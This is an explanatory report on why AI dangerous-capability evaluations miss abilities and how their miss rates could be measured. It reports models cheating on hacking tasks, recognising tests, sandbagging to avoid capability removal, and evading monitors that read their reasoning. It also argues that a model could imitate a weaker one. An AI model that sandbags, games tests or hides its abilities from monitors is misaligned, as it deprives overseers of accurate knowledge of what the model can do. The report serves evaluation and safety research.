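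Kouremetis and colleagues found that their AI judge worked well on short transcripts but missed more cheating in those longer than 100 messages. The average transcript in their study had about 111 messages. They therefore added a program that searched for suspicious commands and search terms. When the program and the judge disagreed, the judge reviewed the transcript again, and a person reviewed any cases still unresolved. Transcripts generally counted as clean when neither found anything, so cheating that both missed could still go unnoticed.

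CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also had people check every case of successful cheating that it reported. Checking only the flagged cases removes false alarms but cannot reveal misses. Someone has to read a random sample of the transcripts that the monitor did not flag to find those.

How testers set up and review a test can greatly change how much cheating they find. CAISI found successful cheating in 0.3% of its transcripts on Cybench, the source of the 23 exercises, and called this a lower bound. Kouremetis and colleagues found a rate of 15% (78 of 506) under the prompt without instructions. They think their broader definition of cheating and the lack of a warning explain part of the difference. CAISI's AI reviewers also identified shortcuts more reliably when they knew the intended solution.

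### What would certification involve?

A certification scheme could start with a calibration set: cases with known answers that every grader has to score. Gélinas, Bérubé and colleagues (2021), in *Validation of the Critical-Care Pain Observation Tool-Neuro in brain-injured adults*, used one to train 47 nurses and researchers. In a 45-minute session, trainees practised on three videos of patients and then scored three more on their own. If a score was off by at least two points out of eight, the trainer explained the rules again. At each site, more than 73% of trainees scored all three test videos acceptably. This shows that a short course can bring most people to a common standard, but the study had no untrained group for comparison.

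For AI graders, the set should include genuine successes, successes by cheating, genuine failures, and failures caused by broken tools. Testers can create these cases themselves, so they know the right answers. *Truthgate* (2026), which tests ways of catching cheating by AI coding agents, did this for an AI judge, which caught all 140 scripted cheats and raised no false alarms on 20 innocent decoys. Its miss rate on similar cheats is probably below about 2%, but its false alarm rate could still be as high as 14%. Cheating that a model invents may be harder to spot than scripted cheating.

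Evaluators need to set the pass mark in advance. In a pilot for the same study, an automated referee wrongly flagged 2 of 57 runs, or 3.5%, which was above its 3% limit. One of the errors occurred because a rule flagged a variable called "nc", which is also the name of a networking tool. To show with 95% confidence that a grader misses fewer than 5% of cases, the set needs at least 59 true cases, and the grader has to catch them all.

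Double grading, in which two people score the same work independently, can reveal an unusually strict grader, as it did among the three chemical and biological experts. It doubles the grading work, so testers might reserve it for results near a threshold and a random sample of the rest. They still need the calibration set because double grading cannot correct a mistake that both graders make.

Blind re-grading gives a grader the same work again without showing the earlier score. The Brazilian examiners gave the same total CRS-R score on two consecutive days to only 60% of patients, although most of the differences were too small to change the diagnosis. Some of those differences could come from overnight changes in the patients, but a transcript stays the same, so any change in an AI grader's verdict comes from the grader. Hiding the model's name as well would prevent graders from marking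 a famous model more generously.

The engineers who write prompts and scaffolds are harder to certify, because when they fail to bring out an ability, there is no successful run to re-grade. One option is to test them on tasks that another team has already got the model to complete, without telling them how, so that any failure would be a known miss. The exam would need to include several models, because the same plain instruction gained 12 clean solutions from Claude Opus 4.8 but lost four from Gemini 3 Flash.

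## Which dangerous capabilities would a standardised evaluation still miss?

Even skilled engineers and graders can find only the abilities that a test gives the model a chance to show. Written rules can remove some obstacles, such as refusals, but others, such as a model deliberately holding back, require a different kind of test.

### Tasks that nobody wrote

A test provides no evidence about abilities its tasks don't require. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* acknowledges that the institute's hacking tasks cover only some of the skills used in real attacks. Only six of the tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest would take 12. Claude Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, even with a small token budget, so the tasks were too short to show the limit of its ability. Song, Xue and colleagues (2025) argue more generally in *Singapore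 Consensus* that research benchmarks fail to capture the complexity of the real world.

The gap matters most when a company treats low scores as evidence that an ability is absent. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes four tests for the Critical threshold in biology, which covers helping an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat. In all four, the model makes predictions from laboratory data, such as which mutations will appear in viruses that infect bacteria. GPT-6 Astra scored below the chosen cutoff on each test, and OpenAI concluded that it did not need to treat the model as Critical. But OpenAI lists creative ideation among the main obstacles to developing such a threat, and none of the four tests measures that directly.

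Repeating or standardising the four tests would not fill this gap. But a protocol can require testers to replace old tasks regularly and to give experts time to probe the model freely. It also helps to allow for unexpected results. In one OpenAI test, Astra had to exploit recently disclosed software flaws, and it found and used two that were previously unknown.

### Refusals that look like inability

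Refusals are easier to deal with, because testers can usually see them. OpenAI scored Astra in two ways on its four tests for the lower, High threshold in biology:

| Test | Threshold | Raw score | Score if refusals count as successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 56% | 63% |
| Errors in published lab protocols | 54% | 41% | 45% |
| Tacit knowledge | 80% | 63% | 90% |
| Errors in unpublished lab protocols | 36% | 48% | 63% |

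On the test of tacit knowledge, meaning know-how that people rarely write down, the result depended on how refusals were scored. Astra answered 38 of the 60 questions correctly, and OpenAI counted another 16 refusals or incomplete answers as successes. The resulting score is an upper bound, because Astra might have got some of the 16 wrong. If we leave them out, as SecureBio does, the score is 38 out of 44, or 86%, which is still above the threshold.

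Testing a version of the model that doesn't refuse removes most of the guesswork about whether a low score reflects refusals or a lack of ability. Anthropic found that such a version of Claude Opus 5 was still far from able to run an online influence campaign on its own, so refusals could not explain the low result. But a non-refusing version doesn't always score higher. OpenAI's non-refusing version of Astra did slightly better than the ordinary version on two of the Critical biology tests and slightly worse on a third, so it makes sense to test both and keep the better score.

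Outside testers often have no access to a version of a model without safeguards. Anthropic released one model in two forms: Claude Fable 5, which has safeguards against high-risk biology and hacking tasks, and Claude Mythos 5, which lacks them and is open only to a small number of trusted partners. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, prompts that the safeguards flagged never reached Fable 5. Most evaluators received a refusal, which they could score as a failure. In Anthropic's own apps, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead, and only a separate log entry recorded the switch. A tester who overlooked the log would have credited Fable 5 with Opus 4.8's answers.

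An evaluation can miss a dangerous capability when the model refuses the task. More attempts would mostly produce more refusals. A protocol can prevent most of these misses by requiring testers to report refusals separately and developers to provide a version of the model without safeguards.

### Methods found after the test, and results revised upward

No protocol can include an elicitation method that nobody has discovered yet. It can, however, require developers to retest a released model when better methods appear. Several published results have risen after the first test, for different reasons:

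- With AISI's usual limit of 2.5 million tokens, GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest hacking tasks every time, but not the sixth. When AISI removed the limit, the model solved the sixth on every attempt too.
- No model had ever completed "Cooling Tower", one of AISI's two simulated networks. A later checkpoint (a saved version of a model from a later point in training) of Claude Mythos Preview then completed it in 3 of 10 attempts.
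- In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete doubled every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, which means growth of almost sixfold a year instead of almost threefold. Two newer models then exceeded both trends.
- OpenAI found that the public grading software for a benchmark on finding software flaws was too inaccurate for models to reach a full score, and replaced it.
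- Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", because incidents during its hacking evaluations had made it less certain.

Only the first case clearly shows an ability that the original test conditions had hidden. The earlier checkpoint of Mythos Preview may have been unable to complete Cooling Tower, though this case shows that a negative result for one checkpoint may not hold for the next. The doubling time changed partly because new models came out, and Anthropic's rating measures risk, not ability.

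None of the five involves a company reversing its verdict that an unchanged model was below a dangerous threshold. This is only weak evidence that such mistakes are rare. Developers have little reason to keep testing an old model once they have released a stronger one, so most of these mistakes would never be discovered.

### Human partners and large teams of agents

A test of what a model can do alone may miss how much it helps a skilled person. OpenAI's Critical threshold for hacking requires a model either to develop attacks "without human intervention" or to carry out a whole attack from a high-level goal. A model could be unable to do either and still help an expert attack far more targets.

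If a model succeeds at each step of a ten-step attack 90% of the time, it completes the attack alone in 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, of attempts. A partner who can rescue any one failed step raises this to 74%. The gain is largest for moderately reliable models, whose results are also the hardest to judge.

The natural way to find such abilities is an uplift study, in which some people attempt a task with the model's help and others attempt it without. OpenAI already draws on laboratory uplift studies in biology. Uplift studies take much longer than automated tests, so they are hard to fit into the few days outside evaluators often have.

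There is even less evidence on large teams of agents. Some scaffolds in earlier experiments divided a task among a few copies of a model, but none of the evaluations cited here used hundreds. Members of a large team can share discoveries and build on each other's work, so testing a team is different from running a model hundreds of times separately. Once someone builds a good scaffold for large teams, a protocol can require evaluators to use it. Until then, a negative result applies only to a model working alone or in a small group.

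### How often do models recognise a test?

A model that can tell a test from real use could behave differently in each. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which were which. The models' AUROC scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. AUROC is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The newest model tested from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than that company's older ones, so models released since then probably do better still.

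This experiment's results also depended on elicitation, because the wording that brought out the most recognition differed between models. A fixed set of questions understated the AUROC by up to 0.08, so Li and colleagues chose the best questions for each model separately.

Recognising a test when asked is different from noticing one unprompted, which researchers measure by counting how often a model mentions being tested in its written reasoning. Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, found such remarks in 41% of GPT-6 Astra's samples at a high reasoning setting and 51% at the highest. GPT-5.5's rate at the high setting was 28%. In OpenAI's simulations of ordinary coding work, the rate was 9.6% for Astra and 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Meta's Muse Spark had the highest rate that Apollo Research's *Scheming research* had recorded up to May 2026.

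These figures could be too low, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it, or too high, because a model that mentions being graded may not believe it is in a test. OpenAI found that some models reasoned about graders and oversight so elaborately that researchers could not easily tell what the models believed.

Recognising a test also does not always change a model's behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a recent study in which models that said they were being tested behaved much as they otherwise would. It cites another which found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. Anthropic reports that this recognition has only modest effects on Claude Sonnet 5's behaviour, although the model mentions tests much more often than its predecessors did.

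Evaluators disagree about how much weight to give a result once a model has recognised the test. Apollo Research considered Astra's low rate of misbehaviour weak evidence either way. *A Calibrated Instrument* mentions an outside evaluator who declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation. A protocol for dangerous capabilities could likewise allow a verdict of "inconclusive", so that testers do not have to report a doubtful failure as a lack of capability.

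### How well do evaluators detect sandbagging?

Most evidence on recognition concerns how models behave rather than what they can do. *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* is the clearest report of a model hiding its abilities. It found that GPT-5 underperformed in some tests to avoid having capabilities removed. The goals researchers had given the model strongly influenced its deceptive behaviour. None of the sources here reports how often models sandbag on dangerous capability tests when nobody has given them a reason to.

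Researchers have better figures for how often they catch a model told to sandbag. OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform on 400 questions about dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 85% to 69%. An AI monitor read Astra's reasoning for signs of sandbagging. When OpenAI also told Astra to avoid detection, the monitor caught fewer than 11% of the questions Astra had failed on purpose, compared with nearly 100% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On software tasks, the monitor caught none of Astra's sandbagging. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch Astra if the model tried to sandbag covertly.

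Detection of sandbagging has declined rapidly. In a 2025 experiment by Chloe Li, Mary Phuong and Noah Siegel, described in Mahran's *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026), a monitor missed 16% to 36% of successful sandbagging by models that knew they were being monitored. Evaluators who relied on that result would have greatly overestimated their chances of catching Astra sandbagging.

*Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) tried out on AI models a test that forensic psychologists use to detect faked memory loss. Someone who doesn't know the answers to 100 four-option questions will get about 25 right by guessing. A score of 17 or lower has only about a 4% chance of occurring by luck, so it suggests that the person knows the answers and is avoiding them. But small models told to underperform tended to favour certain answer positions instead of avoiding the right answers, which keeps scores near chance.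 The test would also have missed Astra, which scored 69%, far above chance.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports the most realistic trial so far. One team prepared five models, two of which it had trained to underperform on some tests. A second team, the auditors, did not know which two and had 160 hours of work to find them. They then had 80 more hours in which they could also train the models. The table shows how likely the auditors thought each model was to be sandbagging.

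| Model | Truth | Auditors' estimate without training | Auditors' estimate with training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest | 95% | 95% |

The auditors classified only one of the five models correctly in the first phase and two in the second. They were even confident that Cedar was the only model fit for release. The rules encouraged extreme estimates, and two sandbagging models are far too few to estimate a miss rate. The other team had also given some honest models odd habits to attract suspicion. In an easier practice round without such habits, the auditors raised no false alarms and clearly identified one of two sandbagging models.

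Repeating a test will not reveal a dangerous capability if the model recognises the test every time and hides the capability. Varying the setting may help, because a model that identifies tests imperfectly could mistake one for real use and reveal the capability. If it had an independent 80% chance of recognising the test in each of ten different settings, the chance that it would fail to recognise at least one would be 89%. But similar settings probably give similar clues, so the true chance is likely to be lower.

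### Why a failed test cannot prove inability

Mahran argues that these difficulties follow from a basic limit on what any examiner can learn by observing behaviour. The argument starts from which inputs each side can tell apart. Let *P*_A(*s*) be what examiner A perceives when shown an input *s*. If two inputs look identical to A, A must judge them identically. The same holds for the model B, which perceives *P*_B(*s*).

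Suppose first that B can tell apart every pair of inputs that A can. Then what A perceives can be worked out from what B perceives, so there is a rule *h* with

*P*_A(*s*) = *h*(*P*_B(*s*)).

B can apply *h* to ignore any extra distinctions it notices and reply exactly as a less perceptive agent would. For example, an examiner who reads only the final answer of a worked solution cannot distinguish a model that also checks the reasoning from one that does not, if the first always replies as the second would.

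Suppose B cannot tell apart two inputs that A can, and no single reply is right for both. B has to treat them alike, so it fails on at least one if A tries both. A model therefore can't fake the ability to tell two such inputs apart, although it can hide that ability if it has it.

A pass shows that the model draws at least the distinctions the test requires. Mahran calls a model cooperative if it passes whenever its perception allows. A cooperative model's failure shows that it lacks some distinction, but a model that may not be cooperative could have failed deliberately. Mahran concludes that a company arguing from behaviour alone that a model lacks an ability must assume that the model is cooperative.

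Harder questions and better scaffolds do not remove this assumption, because a model that perfectly imitates a weaker one can still do so under those conditions. A more perceptive examiner helps only if the imitation is imperfect. Repetition protects against the opposite error, which is crediting a model with a capability it lacks. A model that cannot tell two inputs apart and answers at random has at most a 1 in 4 chance of passing on both, and repeating the pair *m* times lowers this bound to 4⁻ᵐ.

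The argument also implies that there will be false alarms, because someone who treats weak performance as a sign of concealment will accuse models that are simply weak. This happened in the auditing game, where the auditors were 95% sure that a model called Yew was sandbagging. Yew was a small, ordinary model that the other team had altered only to look larger.

The proof shows that a perfect imitation exists, but not that a real model could find one or would try to. It also assumes that perception is exact, but real models draw distinctions with varying reliability. Most importantly, it covers only the distinctions a model can draw, which are necessary but not sufficient for an ability. A model might detect every relevant detail of a problem and still be unable to solve it.

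### When is a lower bound enough?

If the worry is misuse, a company may only need to show that an attacker couldn't get the model to use a dangerous ability, not that the ability is absent. When testers with the same access, skill and budget as a plausible attacker fail to elicit the ability, the result is useful even though it only sets a minimum for what the model can do, because the attacker has no guarantee that the model will cooperate either.

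The strength of this reply depends on three conditions. The first is the number of attackers, which may be large. A model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts has a 97% chance of failing all 29 attempts in a careful test. But if 1,000 people each make ten attempts, they can expect about ten successes. If attackers can recognise a success, testers have to plan for the total number of attempts across all attackers.

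The lower bound a test gives on a model's capabilities also becomes less informative over time, because attackers can use better elicitation methods developed after the test. If attackers can copy the model, they can also retrain it, and the developer can't withdraw it later, so testing should include retraining in that case.

The reply also assumes that the model treats testers and attackers alike. A model that withholds an ability only when it recognises a test may still use it to help an attacker. The comparison with attackers is also irrelevant to the risk that the model will act on its own, because then nobody needs to elicit the ability. The assumption that the model cooperates needs separate support for that risk.

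### Can tests look behind the performance?

Evaluators can also change a model or read its internal states. Doctors do something similar when they use a brain scan to look for covert command-following after a bedside examination has found nothing.

The most promising method is fine-tuning, or training the model a little further. Taylor and colleagues trained models on a single correct answer to a test question. This restored the full performance of both sandbagging models, although the auditors ran out of time to try it on Oak's hidden skill during the game. Fine-tuning falls outside Mahran's limit because it produces a different model, which may no longer hold back.

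Fine-tuning also produces false alarms. The honest model Baobab gained 10 percentage points on difficult science questions after the same training, so the auditors continued to suspect it of sandbagging. Oak gained about 35 points on the hacking tasks, where it had been hiding only about 13, so the training must also have taught it something. This makes fine-tuning better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. The distinction may not matter much for judging danger, since a model that becomes dangerous after training on one example is a serious risk if attackers can train it.

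Fine-tuning can also fail to reveal hidden abilities. Training on one kind of task did not reliably reveal underperformance on another, and training the models not to refuse had no effect on sandbagging. Testers therefore need a correct example of the task they are testing, which may not exist for an attack that no one has carried out. Taylor and colleagues also warn that underperformance that researchers train into a model may be easier to undo than sandbagging that a model arrives at through its own reasoning.

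A second approach adds random noise to the model, which normally lowers its scores. Mahran describes work by Cameron Tice and colleagues in which noise instead raised the scores of models told to underperform, in all 17 combinations of model and benchmark. The evidence for models that hold back without a direct instruction came from only one model. Taylor and colleagues got ambiguous results with a similar method, including gains in honest models.

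A probe, the closest counterpart to a brain scan, is a simple program that searches a model's internal activity for a particular pattern. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that probes could separate test prompts from real ones in all six models studied, with an AUROC above 0.7. In the auditing game, probes for deception gave strong, correct signals on Cedar but missed Oak's sandbagging. They also reacted to harmless habits such as double negatives, which caused false alarms on Baobab. The auditors trusted the probes so little that they disregarded the correct warning about Cedar.

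Brain imaging has similar weaknesses. It misses many patients who can visibly obey commands, and some EEG analyses often raise false alarms. A negative probe result is also weak evidence that a model lacks a distinction, because according to Mahran it can show this only if the probe captures everything in the activity it reads.

However, brain tests in which a patient is asked to imagine playing tennis work only if the patient cooperates. Probes don't require a sandbagging model's cooperation, so a better comparison is with passive brain tests, which don't require the patient to perform a task.

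Evaluators can intervene directly in a model's internal activity. *A Calibrated Instrument* cites a 2025 experiment in which researchers trained a model to act differently in tests, then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved during a test as it did with real users. Outside evaluators seldom have the access to leading commercial models' internals that such methods need, so for now they depend mostly on behaviour, which a sandbagging model can control.

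## Can the clinical figures be carried over, and how could an AI evaluation's miss rate be measured?

*Model Medicine* (Jeong, 2026) argues that engineers who assess AI models are in the same position as doctors, because neither can directly see the internal state they have to judge. That may justify borrowing medicine's methods, but it doesn't justify borrowing its numbers, because how many misses a protocol prevents depends on how people tested before adopting it and why they missed things, and both differ between hospitals and AI developers.

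### How do models differ from patients?

Testers can run thousands of copies of a model at once, whereas the Hangzhou researchers needed a week to examine each patient five times. An AI testing protocol can therefore require far more repetition and variety, which should make its gain larger. A saved copy of a model also doesn't improve between tests, so if it genuinely succeeds the second time, the first test missed the ability. Coma researchers always had to consider whether the patient had improved since the last examination.

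Setting a token budget in the protocol could either reduce missed detections or cause them. AISI describes a model's ability as a curve that rises with its token budget. One of its simulated networks, The Last Ones, would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. A protocol that required a budget of that size would reveal an ability that ordinary tests miss, while one that capped it at 10 million would miss that ability however often testers repeated the run. A correct negative result can also become misleading as tokens get cheaper, even though the model hasn't changed. A miss rate for an AI evaluation therefore means little without a stated token budget.

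The remaining differences probably reduce the gain. A model may recognise a test and hide an ability, which patients have no obvious reason to do. A published standard procedure might also be easier to recognise than an improvised one.

An AI test can also become too easy within months, whereas the 23 items of the CRS-R still suit today's patients after more than twenty years of research. A protocol that worked on one generation of models may suit the next less well. AISI found that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the test set, so testers cannot assume that what they learned from an older model applies to a newer one.

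AI developers start from a better position than the clinicians did because they already run dedicated tests, whereas clinical consensus rests largely on everyday observation. A protocol therefore has fewer misses left to prevent. Lowering the miss rate to 15% prevents about two thirds of misses if the starting rate is 43%, but only a quarter if a developer's existing tests miss 20% of capable models. An outside team with a few days and limited access may be closer to the clinicians' position. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that finding no risks does not show that risks are low, because testers with limited access or resources often miss flaws.

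A large developer would therefore probably gain less than the two thirds seen in Hangzhou. No study seems to have measured any of these effects.

### What is a negative result worth?

The clinical miss rates below come from brain-injured patients and are not estimates for AI, but they can still illustrate how much a miss rate matters.

Suppose evaluators estimate, from a model's predecessors and related tests, that there is a 30% chance it has a certain dangerous capability. Among 100 such models, 30 would have the capability. A test with no false alarms and the Hangzhou clinicians' miss rate of 43% would miss about 13 of those 30 and correctly clear the 70 without it, so the chance that a model with a negative result has the capability would be 13/83, or 16%. With the 15% miss rate of a single structured examination, the chance would be 4.5/74.5, or 6%. Both results follow from the earlier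 formula for the share of negatives that are wrong, with *p* as the chance before the test and *f* as zero.

Now suppose that the test cannot detect the ability in a fifth of capable models, perhaps because they hide it or need a tool that the testers don't have. The test misses all of those and 15% of the rest, so its miss rate is 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.15 = 32%. The remaining chance that the model is capable doubles, from 6% to 12%. The one-fifth figure is arbitrary and doesn't come from the brain tests.

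| Miss rate | 10% chance before the test | 30% chance before the test | 60% chance before the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 2% | 6% | 18% |
| 32% (15%, with a fifth out of reach) | 3% | 12% | 32% |
| 43% | 5% | 16% | 39% |
| 54% (43%, with a fifth out of reach) | 6% | 19% | 45% |

A better protocol helps less when there are dangerous capabilities that neither it nor the old protocol can detect. If a model has a 30% chance of having a dangerous capability before testing, lowering the miss rate from 43% to 15% cuts the chance that it has the capability despite a negative result from 16% to 6%. If neither protocol can detect the capability in a fifth of the models that have it, and the miss rate for the rest falls from 43% to 15%, that chance falls only from 19% to 12%.

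Misses that repeated testing cannot fix can also make a safety target impossible to meet. Suppose a company will accept at most a 5% chance that a cleared model is dangerous. If the chance before testing is 30%, the test needs a miss rate of about 12% or lower. If the test cannot detect a fifth of dangerous models, an 8% chance remains even if it catches all the others, and repeating the test will not reduce it.

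The starting chance matters as much as the test. Two committee members who start at 10% and 60% can accept the same negative result from a test with a 15% miss rate and end up at 2% and 18%. False alarms matter much less here. A false alarm rate of 10% would raise the 6% only to 7%.

### Repeating old evaluations with newer methods

To replace the borrowed numbers, a developer could start by retesting saved models that it once judged to lack a capability. It would use today's best scaffolds, budgets and graders, and count how many verdicts change. Suppose 10 old verdicts were positive and 20 negative, and 5 of the negatives turn positive on retesting. The original tests then missed 5 of 15 capable models, or 33%, and 25% of their negative verdicts were wrong. The developer should retest all the old negatives or a random sample, because picking the suspicious ones would exaggerate the share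 that were wrong.

Published retests suggest that the misses can be large. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, with a simple scaffold and 62.2% with the best public one. If the better scaffold solved everything that the simple one did, the simple one missed 29.2 of 62.2 percentage points, or 47% of what the model could do. If the simple scaffold also solved some tasks that the better one didn't, it missed an even larger share of the tasks solved with either. However, the best scaffolds are often tailored to the benchmark, for example with separate prompts for isolating the bug and writing test cases. An attacker could also tailor a scaffold to a target, but might not have hundreds of similar tasks to practise on.

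In a more extreme case, Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security research team Project Zero, tried to have language models reproduce the systematic approach of a human security researcher. Their framework raised scores on CyberSecEval2, Meta's benchmark for finding and exploiting memory flaws, to as much as 20 times those in the benchmark's original paper, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google's Naptime Framework to Boost Vulnerability Research with AI*. If the same model took both tests, a twentyfold rise means the first test missed 95% of what the second found. Neither retest concerned a company's verdict that a model was below a dangerous threshold, and no developer seems to have published a systematic retest of such verdicts.

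A newer method can be a worse reference standard than an older one. *Elicitation or Expansion?* (2026) found that an optimised scaffold could raise a model's average score but leave it less able to solve harder problems than it was with the original scaffold. Evaluators should therefore count an ability as present if either the old test or the new one shows it. The measured miss rate is still a minimum, because today's best methods will also miss some abilities.

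### Testing the testers on models with known abilities

Retesting cannot reveal an ability that every method so far has missed. Researchers can get around this by hiding a known ability in a model. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, trained models to imitate a much weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. The score with the password shows what the model can do. Testers who don't know the password then try to bring out the ability, and the part they fail to recover is a miss.

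The results depended on the task and the quality of the examples. When the answer was a long text, such as a computer program, training on a single good example often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples. When the task was to explain what was wrong with a piece of code, training on good examples never raised the model's score to the one it got with the password. Training on examples that were often wrong recovered less, however many the researchers used. Good examples may not exist for a dangerous task that no person can do.

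Greenblatt and colleagues measured techniques rather than teams of testers. The auditing game run by Taylor and colleagues tested a team, and its organisers checked that each sandbagging model scored at least 10 percentage points higher with its password on at least one task. But the game was too small to estimate a detection rate, with one team of auditors and ten models over the practice and final games, four of which had hidden abilities. Measuring a miss rate of about 30% to within 10 percentage points would take around 80 verdicts on models with hidden abilities.

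Planted abilities may also be too easy to find. Software engineers met this problem decades ago, when they planted defects in programs to see what share testers would catch. *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections* (Briand, El Emam and colleagues, 1997) cites the objection that planted defects are much easier to find than natural ones. A team could therefore catch 90% of the planted defects but far fewer of the real ones.

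In *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) make the same criticism of earlier models with hidden abilities. If a few rounds of prompting reveal the ability, the testers' success reflects weak hiding rather than their skill. They want a model to hold back only where its overseer would not notice, to keep doing so under pressure, and to retain the ability throughout. Their own model, which withholds software flaws it has found, resisted prompting much better than earlier ones and partly resisted further training.

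The miss rate should be calculated against the ability the altered model retains. Before Finke and colleagues altered their model, it found about 71% of the difficult flaws in the test set. A tester who gets the altered model to report 71% of them has therefore recovered all of that ability, and comparing the score with 100% would wrongly give a miss rate of 29%.

A good set of test models would also include some that lack the ability, mixed in without labels. Otherwise a team could get a perfect score by calling every model dangerous.

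### Estimating what two teams both missed

Capture-recapture requires no planted abilities. *Estimating Absolute Web Crawl Coverage From Longitudinal Set Intersections* (2026) traces the method to work by Petersen in 1896 and Lincoln in 1930. Biologists used it to count wild animals by marking and releasing some, then checking how many animals in a second catch had marks. For an AI model, two teams search separately for dangerous capabilities and then compare their lists.

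Suppose that one team finds 12 capabilities, the other finds 10, and 8 are on both lists. The reasoning is the same as for the human reviewers and the AI monitor looking for cheating: the first team found 80% of the second team's list, so the estimated total is 12/0.80 = 15. In general, if the teams find *n*₁ and *n*₂ capabilities and *c* of them are the same, then

estimated total = *n*₁*n*₂ / *c*.

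The two lists contain 12 + 10 − 8 = 14 different capabilities, which leaves one of the estimated 15 unfound. The estimated miss rates are 20% for the first team (3 of 15), 33% for the second (5 of 15) and 7% for both together (1 of 15).

With so few finds, the estimate is sensitive to small changes. If both teams had found 7 of the same capabilities instead of 8, the estimate would have been 17, with two unfound. The teams also need to write a rule beforehand for when two finds count as the same capability. Counting solved tasks from a fixed list avoids the need for this rule but leaves out anything the list doesn't cover.

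The method assumes that the second team is no more likely to find a capability that the first team found than any other. Shared blind spots break this assumption and make the estimate too low. Suppose the model has 20 capabilities, but 5 of them need a tool that neither team has. The teams could find 12 and 10 of the other 15, with 8 in common, and they would still calculate a total of 15. Six capabilities would remain unfound, rather than the one implied by the estimate, and the first team's miss rate would be 40% rather than 20%.

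The estimate can be too low even if each team has some chance of finding every capability. Suppose 10 capabilities are easy to find and each team finds 90% of them, while 10 are hard to find and each team finds 20%. Each team then finds 11 on average, and about 8.5 of those are the same. The estimated total is 121/8.5, or about 14, although the true total is 20. The overlap is large because both teams find most of the easy ones.

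AI teams are likely to find the same things because they use similar tools, which would make the estimate too low. Lang (2026), who works on cryptography at the software company Red Hat, told a security mailing list that several independent groups using language models were reporting the same flaws during the embargo period, before the flaws were public. Some of these flaws may have been easy to find, but that would also make the estimate too low. If the teams instead divide the work, with one taking biology and the other hacking, they will share few finds and the estimate will be too high.

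Epidemiologists also use capture-recapture to estimate unrecorded deaths and illnesses, and they have ways to reduce the problem of dependence between sources. *Capture-recapture analysis of all-cause mortality data in Bohol, Philippines* merged two official sources that depended heavily on each other before comparing them with church records of deaths. By the same logic, two AI teams that share a scaffold and a task list should count as one. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* strongly recommends at least three sources, because two cannot show how far they depend on each other. *Mapping and population size estimates of people who inject drugs in Afghanistan* had three, so it could choose among eight models with different patterns of dependence.

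Briand and colleagues tested the method on requirements documents that software professionals at NASA had inspected, comparing its estimates with the known number of defects. The estimates were usually too low. With fewer than four inspectors, no version of the method was accurate enough to use. With four or more, the versions that allowed for some defects being harder to find than others had a typical error of 5% to 16%. An AI developer should therefore plan for at least four teams, preferably ones that work differently. *Logarithmic Scores, Power-Law Discoveries* (2026) notes that usability research has long found that different people discover different problems.

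No published study seems to have applied capture-recapture to dangerous capabilities. A related attempt, *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025), estimates how many theorems a language model knows from those it has produced so far. Like capture-recapture, this method is of little use for an ability the model never shows under any condition tested.

### Following up after release

After release, millions of users try things that no tester thought of. A developer could keep a public register of its findings that a model lacks a dangerous ability, and check each newly reported ability against them. It would first have to confirm that the released model had not changed since the evaluation. It would also have to record what the discovery required, because an attack that cost $100,000 in tokens does not contradict a finding about attackers with $1,000 to spend.

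Follow-up can prove that a verdict was wrong, but it gives a poor estimate of the miss rate. Criminals do not report what they find, and most users never look for dangerous abilities, so the number of confirmed mistakes is only a minimum for the true number. No developer seems to publish a register of confirmed mistakes.

*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to estimate, before release, how often a model will fail in ways that testing did not reveal. The method builds on the statistician I. J. Good's estimate of unseen species. If a developer tests a model in *n* realistic sessions and sees *s* kinds of failure exactly once, the chance that the next session will show a new kind is roughly *s*/*n*. With 10 such failures in 2,000 sessions, the chance is 0.5%. At that rate, a service with a million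 sessions a day could expect about 5,000 of them to contain a kind of failure not seen in testing.

A developer who checks this estimate after every session and stops as soon as it looks good will often stop too early. Li, Hays and colleagues therefore calculate an upper limit that stays valid no matter how often the developer checks it. The developer stops testing when the limit falls below a level chosen in advance. On records of real coding sessions, their limit was tighter than the simpler alternatives they compared it with.

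The method counts failures in expected use, not abilities that someone is trying to bring out. It can adjust for a known difference between test sessions and real use, but nobody knows in advance what attackers will ask for. It would therefore be better for estimating the risk that a model does something dangerous unprompted than the risk of misuse.

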